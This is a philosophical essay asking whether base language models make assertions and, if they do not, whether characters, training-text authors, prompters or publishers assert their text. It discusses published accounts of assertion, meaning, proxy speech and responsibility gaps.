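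Defenders of rule accounts often compare assertion to chess. Moving two pieces of wood doesn't count as castling unless the rules of chess are in force, and players have to show some sensitivity to those rules. If you move your pawns like bishops and your opponent doesn't mind, you probably aren't playing chess. *Which Kind of Norm?* considers three ways a rule of assertion might come to be in force: a community tacitly accepts the rule, assertion has the rule by nature, or each speaker has the rule inside her. Each explanation has problems even for people. For example, if we had all accepted one rule, philosophers should find it easier to agree on which rule it is.

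If the rule applies because people accept it, it probably doesn't cover base models. Nobody complains when a contestant in a generated story names the wrong capital of Australia, and a researcher who finds "Sydney" given as the capital in a generated encyclopedia entry will mostly want to know why the model predicted poorly. If the rule is instead part of the nature of assertion, we can't use it to determine whether a base model asserts, because we would need to know that already to tell whether the rule applies.

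It is easier to look for a rule inside the speaker. Text from base models mostly obeys the rules of assertion, because the people who wrote the training text mostly obeyed them. But pretraining rewards a network for predicting that text accurately, which can conflict with those rules. If the text includes school quizzes that mostly name Sydney as Australia's capital, training pushes the network away from giving "Canberra" too high a probability on those quizzes, however well it has stored the right answer. Similarly, a network trained on the records of a chess club whose members often cheat would have to learn to cheat as often as they do. It might know the rules of chess well enough to separate legal from illegal moves perfectly, and use the distinction to predict who cheats when, but those rules wouldn't be the standard for its moves.

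### Moore's paradox: knowing a rule and being under it

An experiment by Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, shows how much a model can do by knowing the rules. It uses a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without people realising, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. The oddness should therefore disappear if she is only reading the first half aloud.

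The researchers tested 12 models on 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed". An imaginary speaker called Robin says that the gate is closed but she doesn't believe that (the Moorean sentence), that it is closed but that's okay (the harmless sentence), or that it is closed but it isn't (the contradiction). The models judged whether what Robin says makes sense. Overall, they accepted the harmless sentence most often, then the Moorean sentence, then the contradiction, which is the same order in which people rank them. Rewording the Moorean sentence or inserting other material in the middle didn't make any family of models more likely to accept it, so they weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words.

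In the next scenario, Robin is in a classroom where a teacher asks the pupils to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The table shows how much more often the models accepted each sentence in the classroom than when Robin simply asserted it.

| What Robin says | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
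|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence, with the first half from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| The harmless sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last sentence is a control with the same odd form, but its first half isn't on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting it. The models made a large allowance only for what she was reading out, so they applied the distinction between force and content quite well.

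Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models got there by thinking about what Robin would be willing to assert. They described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and whether she was asserting anything. In some prompts, the models rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation. In others, they rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. The two sets of answers should fit together:

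$$P(\text{situation}\mid\text{sentence}) \propto P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{sentence}\mid\text{situation})$$

If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, then hearing her say it rules that situation out, however common the situation is.

The models' answers were often inconsistent. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something but a feeling stops her from believing it, like a visitor on a glass skywalk who has read the inspection report and still expects to fall. Seven of the models judged that Robin would say the opposite of what her evidence shows and would not say the Moorean sentence. But when the same models were asked who might have said the Moorean sentence, they included her. With reasoning on, the models included 27% to 58% of the situations they had excluded, depending on the model family. With reasoning off, they included 2% to 34%.

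The models' written reasoning suggests that they were applying a rule instead. When they saw the Moorean sentence without context, they cited a rule in 70% of the reasoning traces, either by naming Moore's paradox or by stating that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence on that basis. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

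I would weaken this claim a little if "models" means all of them, since one model gave matching answers in every situation with reasoning on or off, and two more did so with reasoning off. People might be inconsistent here too. A listener who has just heard something strange will probably look for anyone who could have meant it, including people she wouldn't have expected to say it. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how it reached its answer.

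The 12 models also appear to have been through post-training. All have a reasoning mode, the three Gemma models are labeled as instruction-tuned, and the list contains no base checkpoint. A base model could have learned the same rule from philosophy articles, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The speaker in these tests is always Robin, not the model. A chess commentator can know every rule of the game without being bound by any of them when she moves pieces to illustrate a point. A small child who says something false can deserve correction years before she could state a rule of assertion. So neither a perfect score nor a terrible one on Moore's paradox would show whether a model's own sentences come under the rule.

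### Defending, retracting and staying consistent

On commitment accounts such as Brandom's, the encyclopedist asserts something by taking on a responsibility to other people. In his work on the formal rules of dialogue, the philosopher Charles Hamblin pictured each participant as having a store of commitments. Statements add commitments to the store, and retractions remove them.

These accounts suggest some practical tests. Williams and Bayne say we expect people who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their reasons, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and take it back if it turns out to be unsupported. They think advanced chatbots do all this impressively well, though far from perfectly.

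A base model's text can also meet this condition in the right kind of document. Suppose that in an interview transcript, a geographer says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If the interviewer then asks how she knows, a good base model will probably write her a decent answer. Contradictions between this transcript and other documents don't matter, because Hamblin's commitment stores only cover one dialogue.

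The difficulty is in whose statements the model defends. Suppose the geographer has said "Sydney". The software may have drawn that word, or the user may have typed it, but the network receives the same tokens and computes the same probabilities. It is exactly as likely to defend a sentence that somebody else put there as one that it helped to produce. In Hamblin's picture, each participant answers for her own statements and not for the other person's. Nothing in a base model draws that line. (A chatbot is somewhat better off, because its chat format marks which turns are the assistant's, although a developer can write words into those turns.)

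The document is a base model's only store of commitments, and the user can edit it. If the user deletes "Sydney" and runs the model again, the model has nothing left to retract. By contrast, a witness has still made her statement even if someone shreds the transcript.

Brandom's followers would treat these tests only as evidence of commitment, because commitment itself depends on what people can hold one another to. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) uses his ideas to argue that asserting is an action, and that only a moral agent can take part in giving and evaluating reasons. If machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't be accountable for the truth of their outputs either. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* stresses that the commitments people take on in speech are interpersonal and directed at particular speakers. A chatbot at least addresses its user,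 but someone who gives a base model half an encyclopedia entry to continue isn't a party to any exchange in the text.

### Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements

Most writers on this subject treat large language models as a single category, but Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, assess base models separately. They hold that an entity can assert only if it produces outputs with descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. In their view, the outputs of base models lack descriptive functions. They add that the outputs of models fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may have these functions, but that nobody can sanction those models in the relevant sense.

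An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to match the world. A barometer's needle is supposed to show the air pressure, so it fails if it points to the wrong number, even if most barometers nearby show the same number. Williams and Bayne report Butlin and Viebahn's view that the outputs of a model trained only on next-token prediction may function merely to be statistically probable. By that standard, "Sydney" would be a successful output if most writers would have named it as the capital of Australia, even though the capital is Canberra.

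Being in the indicative mood is not enough to give a base model's sentence a descriptive function. On Millikan's account the mood has the function of producing beliefs, but actors' lines are often in the indicative too, and actors don't assert them. Butlin and Viebahn need the function to belong to the outputs of the particular system, and they look for it in how the system was trained. Their verdict is therefore safest for older base models. Developers who finish pretraining with billions of tokens of instructions and good answers are arguably selecting for accuracy to some extent, even though the model is still only learning to predict those tokens. Outputs might also acquire a function from how people use them, which would make base models with regular users a harder case too.

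Sanctionability is meant to explain how the rules of assertion come to be in force for someone, which the comparison with chess left open. It has three conditions:

1. Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

A historian who keeps getting dates wrong meets all of them. Her colleagues stop relying on her, she notices, and it hurts her career.

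According to Butlin and Viebahn, we keep track of how reliable chatbots are. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to whether we find them credible, because human judgments of their credibility shape them during fine-tuning. But there is little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for them. Butlin and Viebahn don't offer a theory of interests, but they suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its environment.

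They think responding to criticism isn't enough for assertion if nothing is at stake for the responder, and they use an imaginary thermometer to show why. People press a button on it when a reading is wrong, and after a certain number of presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. So people track its reliability and it responds to what they find, but it still seems wrong to say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

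Butlin and Viebahn don't need sanctionability to exclude base models, but base models do badly on that condition too. People can measure how often a base model is right, but they would have to decide whether to rate the network or an author it simulates. The network's record mixes encyclopedia entries with comic stories, and a simulated author seldom lasts long enough to earn a reputation. Base models also aren't sensitive to their record, since the human judgments that might make them so only come in after pretraining. A rebuke in the prompt may change how a character talks, but it doesn't change the weights or affect the next document. In these respects a base model is further from asserting than the thermometer, whose readings are supposed to be accurate and become more accurate when people complain.

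The requirement that losing credibility be bad for the speaker is open to challenge. A dying man who tells his nurse where he hid his will has no reputation left to protect, but he has certainly made an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is still the kind of being that others can sanction, even if they no longer have time to do so. Toddlers are harder for the requirement to accommodate. Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for very young children in any robust sense, yet a toddler who points at a picture and says "dino!" seems to be doing something close to asserting.

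### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also thinks that an asserter has to care about something, but in this case it is the other person. When an assertion succeeds in the ideal way, the speaker is cooperating with a listener who wants to find something out. That takes what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to your partner's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. The argument has two halves:

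- Speaking cooperatively requires discursive respect. Current language models can't have it, so they can't speak cooperatively.
- To assert, you need to be able to pass on knowledge in the way that ideal assertions do, and for that you need to be able to speak cooperatively. So current language models can't assert.

Almotahari supports the claim that models lack discursive respect by looking at what we owe them. If two people are cooperating and one shows the other discursive respect, fairness requires the other to return it. That is why you owe someone an apology if you walk off while they are answering your question, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the tab while it is responding. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot can't have been showing you anything like discursive respect.

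This also gives Almotahari a reply to the philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement of a gate change should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words. Ideally, passengers who hear it from an employee are learning from someone who is trying to get it right for them, whereas they learn it from a computer roughly as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

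The inference from what we owe chatbots to what they lack seems weak. Closing the tab may feel harmless only because we already assume that nobody is there, and some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares these people to gamers who feel uncomfortable about hurting virtual dogs they know aren't real. The comparison may be right, but only someone already convinced that chatbots lack respect has reason to accept it.

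We don't need this step with a base model, because discursive respect is directed at a conversational partner, and a base model finishing an encyclopedia entry doesn't have one. Almotahari also mentions a more direct reason for denying respect to language models, that their training objective makes no reference to whether the text is correct. That describes pretraining much better than the training a chatbot gets afterwards.

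However, Almotahari reserves "assertion" for a technical sense that excludes a lot of ordinary talk. Very young children may not be able to cooperate in the required way, and Almotahari accepts that they assert things only in the everyday sense. A base model could likewise fail this test and still assert things in the everyday sense.

### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think the example of toddlers shows that we shouldn't expect a yes-or-no answer to whether a speaker makes assertions. When a parent asks, "What did you do today?" and a toddler says "zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she may only partly understand the word and has little idea what other people believe. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, meaning that her speech has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only in part. Other philosophers object that nobody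 can half-assert something, just as nobody can half-promise or half-bet. But it would be surprising if children went from babbling to telling people things all at once.

Williams and Bayne then argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too. They don't make this claim about base models, and many of their reasons for it look weaker when applied to base models.

| Ground for counting chatbots as proto-asserters | How it fares for a base model |
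|---|---|
| Their outputs have the function of being informative | Mostly lost, since training rewards likely text |
| They switch between stating, asking, pretending and quoting | The text does, but there is no default mode in which the model speaks for itself |
| They defend, explain and retract what they have said | Only within a document, and equally for sentences that the user typed |
| They partly understand their words | Survives |
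| They have states somewhat like beliefs and intentions | Largely survives |
| They are sensitive to what their audience knows and needs | Only to the audience that the document implies |
| They respond to correction | Only within a document |

The case for partial understanding still holds for base models because it doesn't depend on chatbot training. Williams and Bayne argue that grasping concepts such as infinity or gene depends mainly on knowing how they connect to other concepts, which a system could learn from text. They point out that a blind person can have a partial grasp even of "red".

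The strongest grounds for saying that base models make assertions therefore concern what happens inside the network. Those that concern its interactions with people hold only within the document, or not at all. For a toddler, roughly the reverse is true. She may understand less about dinosaurs than a base model does, but she is answering her parent about her own day, and if someone tells her that it's a rhinoceros, she may get it right next time.

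The definition of a proto-asserter seems too generous, because a base model meets it just by having some of the features. Williams and Bayne face a similar worry about the self-recalibrating thermometer, and they reply that it lacks understanding, belief-like states and much else. A base model has more of those features than the thermometer does, but it lacks the ones the thermometer has, and we can't tell which of the two is closer to asserting by counting features. I think the child's "zoo!" looks like an early assertion because the child is telling someone something, however clumsily, and this is the respect in which a base model least resembles an asserter.

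### Are the theories too human?

The theories themselves may also be at fault. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that current accounts of assertion are "parochial" and "too anthropocentric" because they include features that human communication just happens to have. They predict that philosophers who abstract away from those features will find a notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to produce the new theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, and that Cappelen and Dever do neither.

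Cappelen has elsewhere gone further and denied that "assertion" picks out a real type of act. He argues that what we expect of speakers varies so much between contexts that we don't need the category to explain anything important about language. If he is right, the question of whether base models make assertions has no single answer. We could still ask narrower questions, such as whether their text informs people or whether anyone is accountable for it, and the answers could differ.

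The charge of human-centredness has some force against Grice's three intentions, and perhaps against the requirement that a speaker have something to lose. But even a very abstract notion of assertion has to distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it off a worksheet. The most promising way to draw that distinction for a base model wrongly counts some fictional dialogue as assertion. On this proposal, the model asserts a sentence when its own stored information drives the prediction, as in the encyclopedia entry, and not when a character's ignorance does. If the contestant in the comic story had a rival who knew her geography and answered "Canberra", the model would get that line of dialogue from the same stored fact it uses in the encyclopedia entry, so the proposal would count it as the model's assertion.

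## If the model asserts nothing, does anyone else assert the text?

A printing press asserts nothing, but the newspapers it prints contain assertions because reporters and editors vouch for the contents. Similarly, even if a base model asserts nothing when it completes "The capital of Australia is", someone else might be asserting the result. The candidates are the character whose text the model is continuing, the people who wrote its training text, and the people who prompt it or publish its output.

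### Characters and make-believe

The contestant in the comic quiz story asserts that Sydney is the capital, but only within the story. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, gives a similar account of all machine-generated text. Most philosophers think that words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, from the conventions that speakers follow, or from speakers' causal links to the things they talk about. Mallory accepts that text generators have none of these and that their output is therefore literally meaningless. Yet people read it, reply to it and learn from it. Mallory thinks they are usually playing a game of make-believe, in which a fictional character says meaningful things to them, rather than being confused about what the text is.

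Mallory takes the idea of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton. For Walton, something is fictional if a game requires its players to imagine it, and a prop is a real object that helps determine what they should imagine. It doesn't matter why anyone made the prop. If the actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. Walton also describes cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears. People could enjoy the story while knowing that nobody wrote it.

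Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as a sign of how easily the program produced delusions. Mallory points out that if she had believed she was talking to a new kind of intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely absorbed in the conversation, like a theatregoer crying over a character's death, and wanted some privacy.

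If Mallory is right, a fictional character's assertions aren't real assertions. Mallory says fictional truth isn't a kind of truth, any more than a fake Bruegel is a kind of Bruegel, and the same seems to hold for fictional assertion. On this view, even "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, although everyone knows how to get useful information from it.

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts advanced chatbots on a level with pocket calculators. Mallory does think that we use calculators by pretending to ask them questions, and that chatbots are just more convincing props. Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots are closer to human speakers than calculators are, in substance and not only in appearance. They may well be right, but that doesn't refute fictionalism. A flight simulator has far more in common with an aeroplane than a cardboard box does, but a child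 who sits in either is only pretending to fly. Mallory explicitly allows that a network may represent the world internally even if its text means nothing.

The objection is even weaker against a base model, because a base model has no default character. A reader looking for a speaker has to find one in the document. In this respect, fictionalism fits base models better than chatbots.

In another respect it fits them worse, because Mallory's examples mostly involve people having a conversation. A researcher who checks whether a generated encyclopedia entry contains "Canberra" doesn't need to imagine a reference writer telling her so. Someone who finds the entry online and thinks a person wrote it is mistaken rather than pretending, and Mallory agrees that people in his position have false beliefs. So whether there is any make-believe depends on the reader. But none of these readers has found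 a real speaker. The researcher isn't looking for one, the mistaken reader believes in one who doesn't exist, and a reader who plays along only imagines one.

### The people who wrote the training text

People wrote most of the text that a base model learns from, and many of them meant what they wrote, so the model may pass on what they said. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), examine a similar view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are tools for transmitting culture, like libraries and photocopiers. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, his name on the copy still refers to him. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning because the copy gets it through a causal connection to words that a person wrote.

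Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and it is less obvious how those could inherit a meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider two much simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from its training text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is a fluke, like letters formed in sand by the wind. The second program takes a sentence that a person wrote and swaps in different names, so it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it seems to mean something because the program reliably preserves the structure that binds the words into a sentence.

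Modern language models resemble the second program, according to Lederman and Mahowald, because they preserve intelligibility. A text is intelligible in their sense if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. A rough test is whether the output would change with the training text. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, but would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. The text doesn't have to be true, so "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can inherit a meaning as easily as the correct sentence can. Post-training doesn't matter either, since Lederman and Mahowald explicitly include models that have had no human feedback.

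They are not convinced that bibliotechnism is correct, however, because models can also invent names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and list some facts. GPT-4 produced "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text, because nobody there uses it for him. In a harder version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts.

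Lederman and Mahowald consider whether some human's intentions could give these names their reference:

- The people who give feedback in post-training can't be essential, because models without such feedback could probably do the task well enough.
- The creators' intentions give odd results. One team might build a model to chat, while another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be strange if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.
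- The user's intentions can't be essential either, since a program that generates random prompts could produce the right prompt by chance.
- The reader's intentions are the most promising option, but they make meaning too easy to come by. If frogs evolved to croak something that sounded like "rain" on nights before it rained, people could learn about the weather from them, but the frogs' croak still wouldn't be an English word.

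The problem would go away if the model had intentions of its own. Some philosophers, known as interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can make a case that language models have them. That case is harder to make for a base model, because no single set of beliefs explains why it writes "Canberra" in one document and "Sydney" in another. Within one document, attributing beliefs to the author often explains the text well, but that author is simulated, so the beliefs belong to a fictional character.

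### Does the text mean anything at all?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject inherited meaning in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, which suggests that her intention, rather than her listeners' interpretation, settles what "bat" means here. They extend the argument to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something about the speaker has to connect it to the conventions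 of one actual language. It is enough if Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat", even if she has no conscious plan.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model plays this role, because the model processes numerical codes for tokens and represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. But the list is the same only when the token enters the network. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the network's internal state differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that these states, too, are open to many interpretations.

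Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the appearance of meaning by pretence, much as Mallory does. If ants left a trail that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", Sita would automatically read it as English, but if pressed, she would agree that the trail meant nothing. They call what she reads into it "ersatz meaning". Treating a chatbot's output this way is often useful, because a reader who chooses the most sensible interpretation will often learn something true.

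Hattiangadi and Schoubye also respond directly to Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same output as one trained on ours. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility, only to patterns that usually accompany it.

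Photocopiers fail this test too. A copier would print the same marks whether the original was in English or English*, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning. The copy means whatever the original means. A defender of inherited meaning can say the same about a language model, whose output would mean one thing in our world and something else in the world of English*.

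For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the key difference between the two cases is that Carson had intentions about the text that the copier reproduces, while nobody had any about a sentence that a model has just put together. That distinction is reasonable if meaning has to come from an intention about the whole sentence. But that requirement would make "Plato was born in 1564" meaningless when the name-swapping program prints it, which is hard to accept because it is clear what would make the sentence true.

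An essay on the same question, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, traces the meaning to the designers instead. It gives the example of a bank that sends automatic emails to a father and son who are both called Samuel and share an email account. "Message for SAMUEL" refers to one of them because the bank and its customers set up the system to work that way, even though nobody at the bank is thinking of either. The essay argues that ChatGPT's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to give true answers to questions. This argument is much less plausible for a base model, which its developers trained to predict text. Lederman and Mahowald's example of the two teams is also a problem for the essay.

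### Why the assertions don't come with the meaning

Even if Lederman and Mahowald are right that a base model's sentences inherit their meaning, the people who wrote the training text haven't asserted those sentences. A kidnapper who makes a ransom note by cutting words out of newspapers relies on the meanings those words had in the original articles, but the kidnapper is demanding the money, not the journalists who wrote the articles. A base model also puts other people's words together in a new order, but nobody arranges them to say something, as the kidnapper does.

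Lederman and Mahowald distinguish between what words mean and what an agent means by them, and they defend inherited meaning only for the words. Content is easy to inherit because it stays largely the same from one use to the next, but force varies. If the model's "Sydney" sentence derives partly from a pupil's wrong answer and partly from a list warning against common mistakes, there is no reason for it to inherit the pupil's assertion rather than the warning.

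The case for inherited assertion is strongest when a model has memorised a passage and reproduces it word for word, almost as a photocopier would. If the passage comes from an encyclopedia, a person did assert it, but she asserted it in her article and at a particular time. If she wrote in 2010 that the prime minister took office "this year", and a base model puts her sentence into an entry dated 2026, she hasn't made a claim about 2026.

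Attributing the model's text to these writers would also make them answerable for things they never said. A geographer may have named Canberra as Australia's capital in every article she published. If a model combines her phrasing with someone else's mistake, she isn't obliged to correct the result.

### Speaking through a proxy

People can make assertions through others, and perhaps through machines. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, gives the example of Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy a bag of whole wheat flour and leaves the details to her. Lisa chooses the words, but if someone asks why they bought whole wheat flour, Bart has to answer. Nickel calls this proxy speech. A machine can supply the content of a message whose force comes from the person or company using the machine.

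This explains how a company can be responsible for words that nobody there has thought of. Nickel notes that a route planner can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no person has ever considered. If an airline's automatic system sells tickets at yesterday's prices, the airline might argue that it never intended to agree to those sales. Nickel thinks laws and institutions partly settle such disputes, since they can determine when a machine speaks and on whose behalf.

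Mitchell Green and Jan Michel defend a similar view. In their example, which Williams and Bayne discuss, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system sends out, so any fine a driver receives comes from the police.

Williams and Bayne object that ordinary use of a chatbot has no equivalent of Bart or the police department. A proxy has to speak on behalf of someone, the principal, but an algorithm generates a chatbot's replies without any person directly involved. The objection is stronger for a base model's continuation. The developers can hardly endorse everything the model writes, since that would include both "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. The person who typed the prompt has not sent the model to tell anyone anything either. If she is alone and wants to know the capital, treating her as the principal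 would mean that she is using the model to tell herself the answer.

Someone who publishes a base model's text may assert it. Suppose a travel website automatically posts entries from a base model under the heading "Facts about Australia", and nobody reads them first. If an entry names Sydney as the capital, visitors can fairly say that the website told them so. The owner has asserted it on theories that define assertion by commitment, much as a manager is committed to letters she signs unread. It is less clear whether the owner has asserted it on theories that require a belief or an intention about the particular claim, because she may know that the capital is Canberra and have no idea what the entry says. If she posts the same text under the heading "Unedited samples from a language model", she doesn't endorse it on any of these theories.

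Williams and Bayne take a second objection to the proxy account from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy may be just a conduit, like someone who reads out another person's script, in which case the machine isn't asserting anything itself. Or the proxy may have more freedom, like a spokesperson who decides how to present an employer's views. But then it makes its own assertions about what the employer thinks, and it needs the understanding, attitudes and accountability that the proxy account was meant to avoid. Williams and Bayne find it unsatisfying to treat chatbots as conduits because this ignores how much chatbots seem to do.

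That complaint has much less force for base models, since it assumes that the model at least appears to speak independently. The no-commitment argument would lead us to expect a base model to be something close to a conduit. The website owner asserts the entry, and the model supplies the words. The comparison with a script isn't perfect, because somebody writes a script before anyone reads it out, but Nickel's account lets the machine supply content that its principal has never considered.

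### One model with two jobs

How people use a base model may also affect what its text is for. Butlin and Viebahn look for the function of a model's outputs in its training, which is why they think base models lack descriptive functions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes looking at people's purposes instead. It defines a system's deployment function as whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its deployment function, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

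A part of the system has a function too if it contributes to what the whole is for, even if nobody knows how. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but according to the abstract, the minerals still had the function of forming them, because the plates helped the concrete do its job. The parts of a neural network could have functions in the same way, even though its engineers don't know what most of them do.

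Suppose a novelist spends a week drafting her comic story with a base model. The next week, a quiz setter uses the same model to find answers. He types a list of questions with correct answers, adds "What is the capital of Australia?" and lets the model continue. "Sydney" may be exactly what the novelist needs, but for the quiz setter it is a failure. If training alone determines the function of the model's outputs, that function is the same in both weeks, because the model was trained to predict text. If deployment determines it, the outputs acquired a descriptive function when the quiz setter began using the model.

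The role of a network component also depends on the task. A component that keeps the text consistent with the contestant's earlier blunders helps the novelist. If the quiz setter's list happens to contain a wrong answer, the same component may lead the model to give another one, and then it hinders him. That is a sensible description of his problem, and according to the abstract, interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, usually want to explain how a model performs at the tasks people use it for.

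But deployment functions are too easy to acquire to show that anyone is making an assertion. By the same definition, someone who tosses a coin to settle questions of geography gives the coin the function of answering them, even though the answers will be unreliable. And if the novelist and the quiz setter prompt the same server at the same time, the model has both functions at once, so each function must belong to a particular use of the model rather than to its weights.

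The abstract is about what internal states represent and makes no claim about assertion. Applied to assertion, its account removes one reason for denying that a base model can assert, namely that its outputs aren't supposed to be true, but it doesn't identify anyone as the speaker. When the quiz setter looks up answers for himself, he is the one who wants them to be true, but he doesn't assert "Canberra" until he reads it out to the teams as the correct answer.

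### When nobody is responsible

Nickel allows that sometimes nobody may be responsible for a machine's speech. Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this will happen often with advanced chatbots. A responsibility gap arises when we would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody qualifies, usually because nobody could control or foresee it. Self-driving cars are the standard example. Löhr thinks speech creates a special kind of gap, because a speaker owes the truth to the particular people she speaks to, while a dangerous driver is answerable to everyone.

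Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner. If you order chocolate through it and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology, because the assistant was acting as Amazon's proxy. But if it wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be wrong to blame Amazon, because Amazon said the device would make mistakes while it learned, and the engineers couldn't have predicted that particular sentence. Löhr would rather extend our idea of responsibility to the chatbot itself than accept that it isn't really speaking, which, Löhr argues, would leave us with no vocabulary for what it is doing.

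Amazon may still be answerable for the text. A newspaper that prints a weather forecast can't control the weather, and its readers know that forecasts are often wrong, but they can still complain to the newspaper. Warning people about mistakes may weaken a company's commitment to each sentence without removing it. How much commitment remains depends on what the company invites its customers to rely on.

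Base models also differ from Löhr's assistant in that their weights don't normally change in response to the people who use them, though the random draw still makes individual sentences hard to predict. More importantly, a generated encyclopedia entry has no listener who is owed the truth. We can also say that the model continued the entry with "Sydney" without implying that it told anyone anything. This makes Löhr's second option, which seems so unattractive for a personal assistant, fairly easy to accept for a base model.

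Calling the speaker fictional doesn't settle who is responsible for the text's effects. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues treat chatbots as fictional characters and still ask who, if anyone, is responsible when conversations with them lead someone to self-harm or to hurt other people. They compare chatbots with novels and video games, partly by how much control the creators have over the content. A base model's developers have far less control over a particular sentence than a novelist does, but the person who writes the prompt may have a lot. The developers or the prompt writer could be to blame for harm the text causes even if they asserted none of it, just as someone who leaves a realistic fake road sign in a public place could be to blame for an accident.

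If a researcher generates an entry that names Sydney as Australia's capital and then deletes it, nobody has asserted it. This leaves no responsibility gap, because nobody has reason to look for someone to blame. A gap can arise if the text instead reaches readers who expect an author. Suppose the researcher posts the entry in a clearly labelled collection of samples. An automated program copies it without the label, and it ends up on a reference site that its owner abandoned years ago. A student who gets a question wrong by relying on it has a fair complaint, but the researcher labelled the text honestly and the site's owner never knew about it.

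## How can text that nobody asserts still carry information?

The student who relied on a generated entry was unlucky. Most of the capitals on such a site would probably be right, and she could have learned them there even though nobody had asserted any of them. People often learn things nobody has told them, as when they see smoke and conclude there is a fire.

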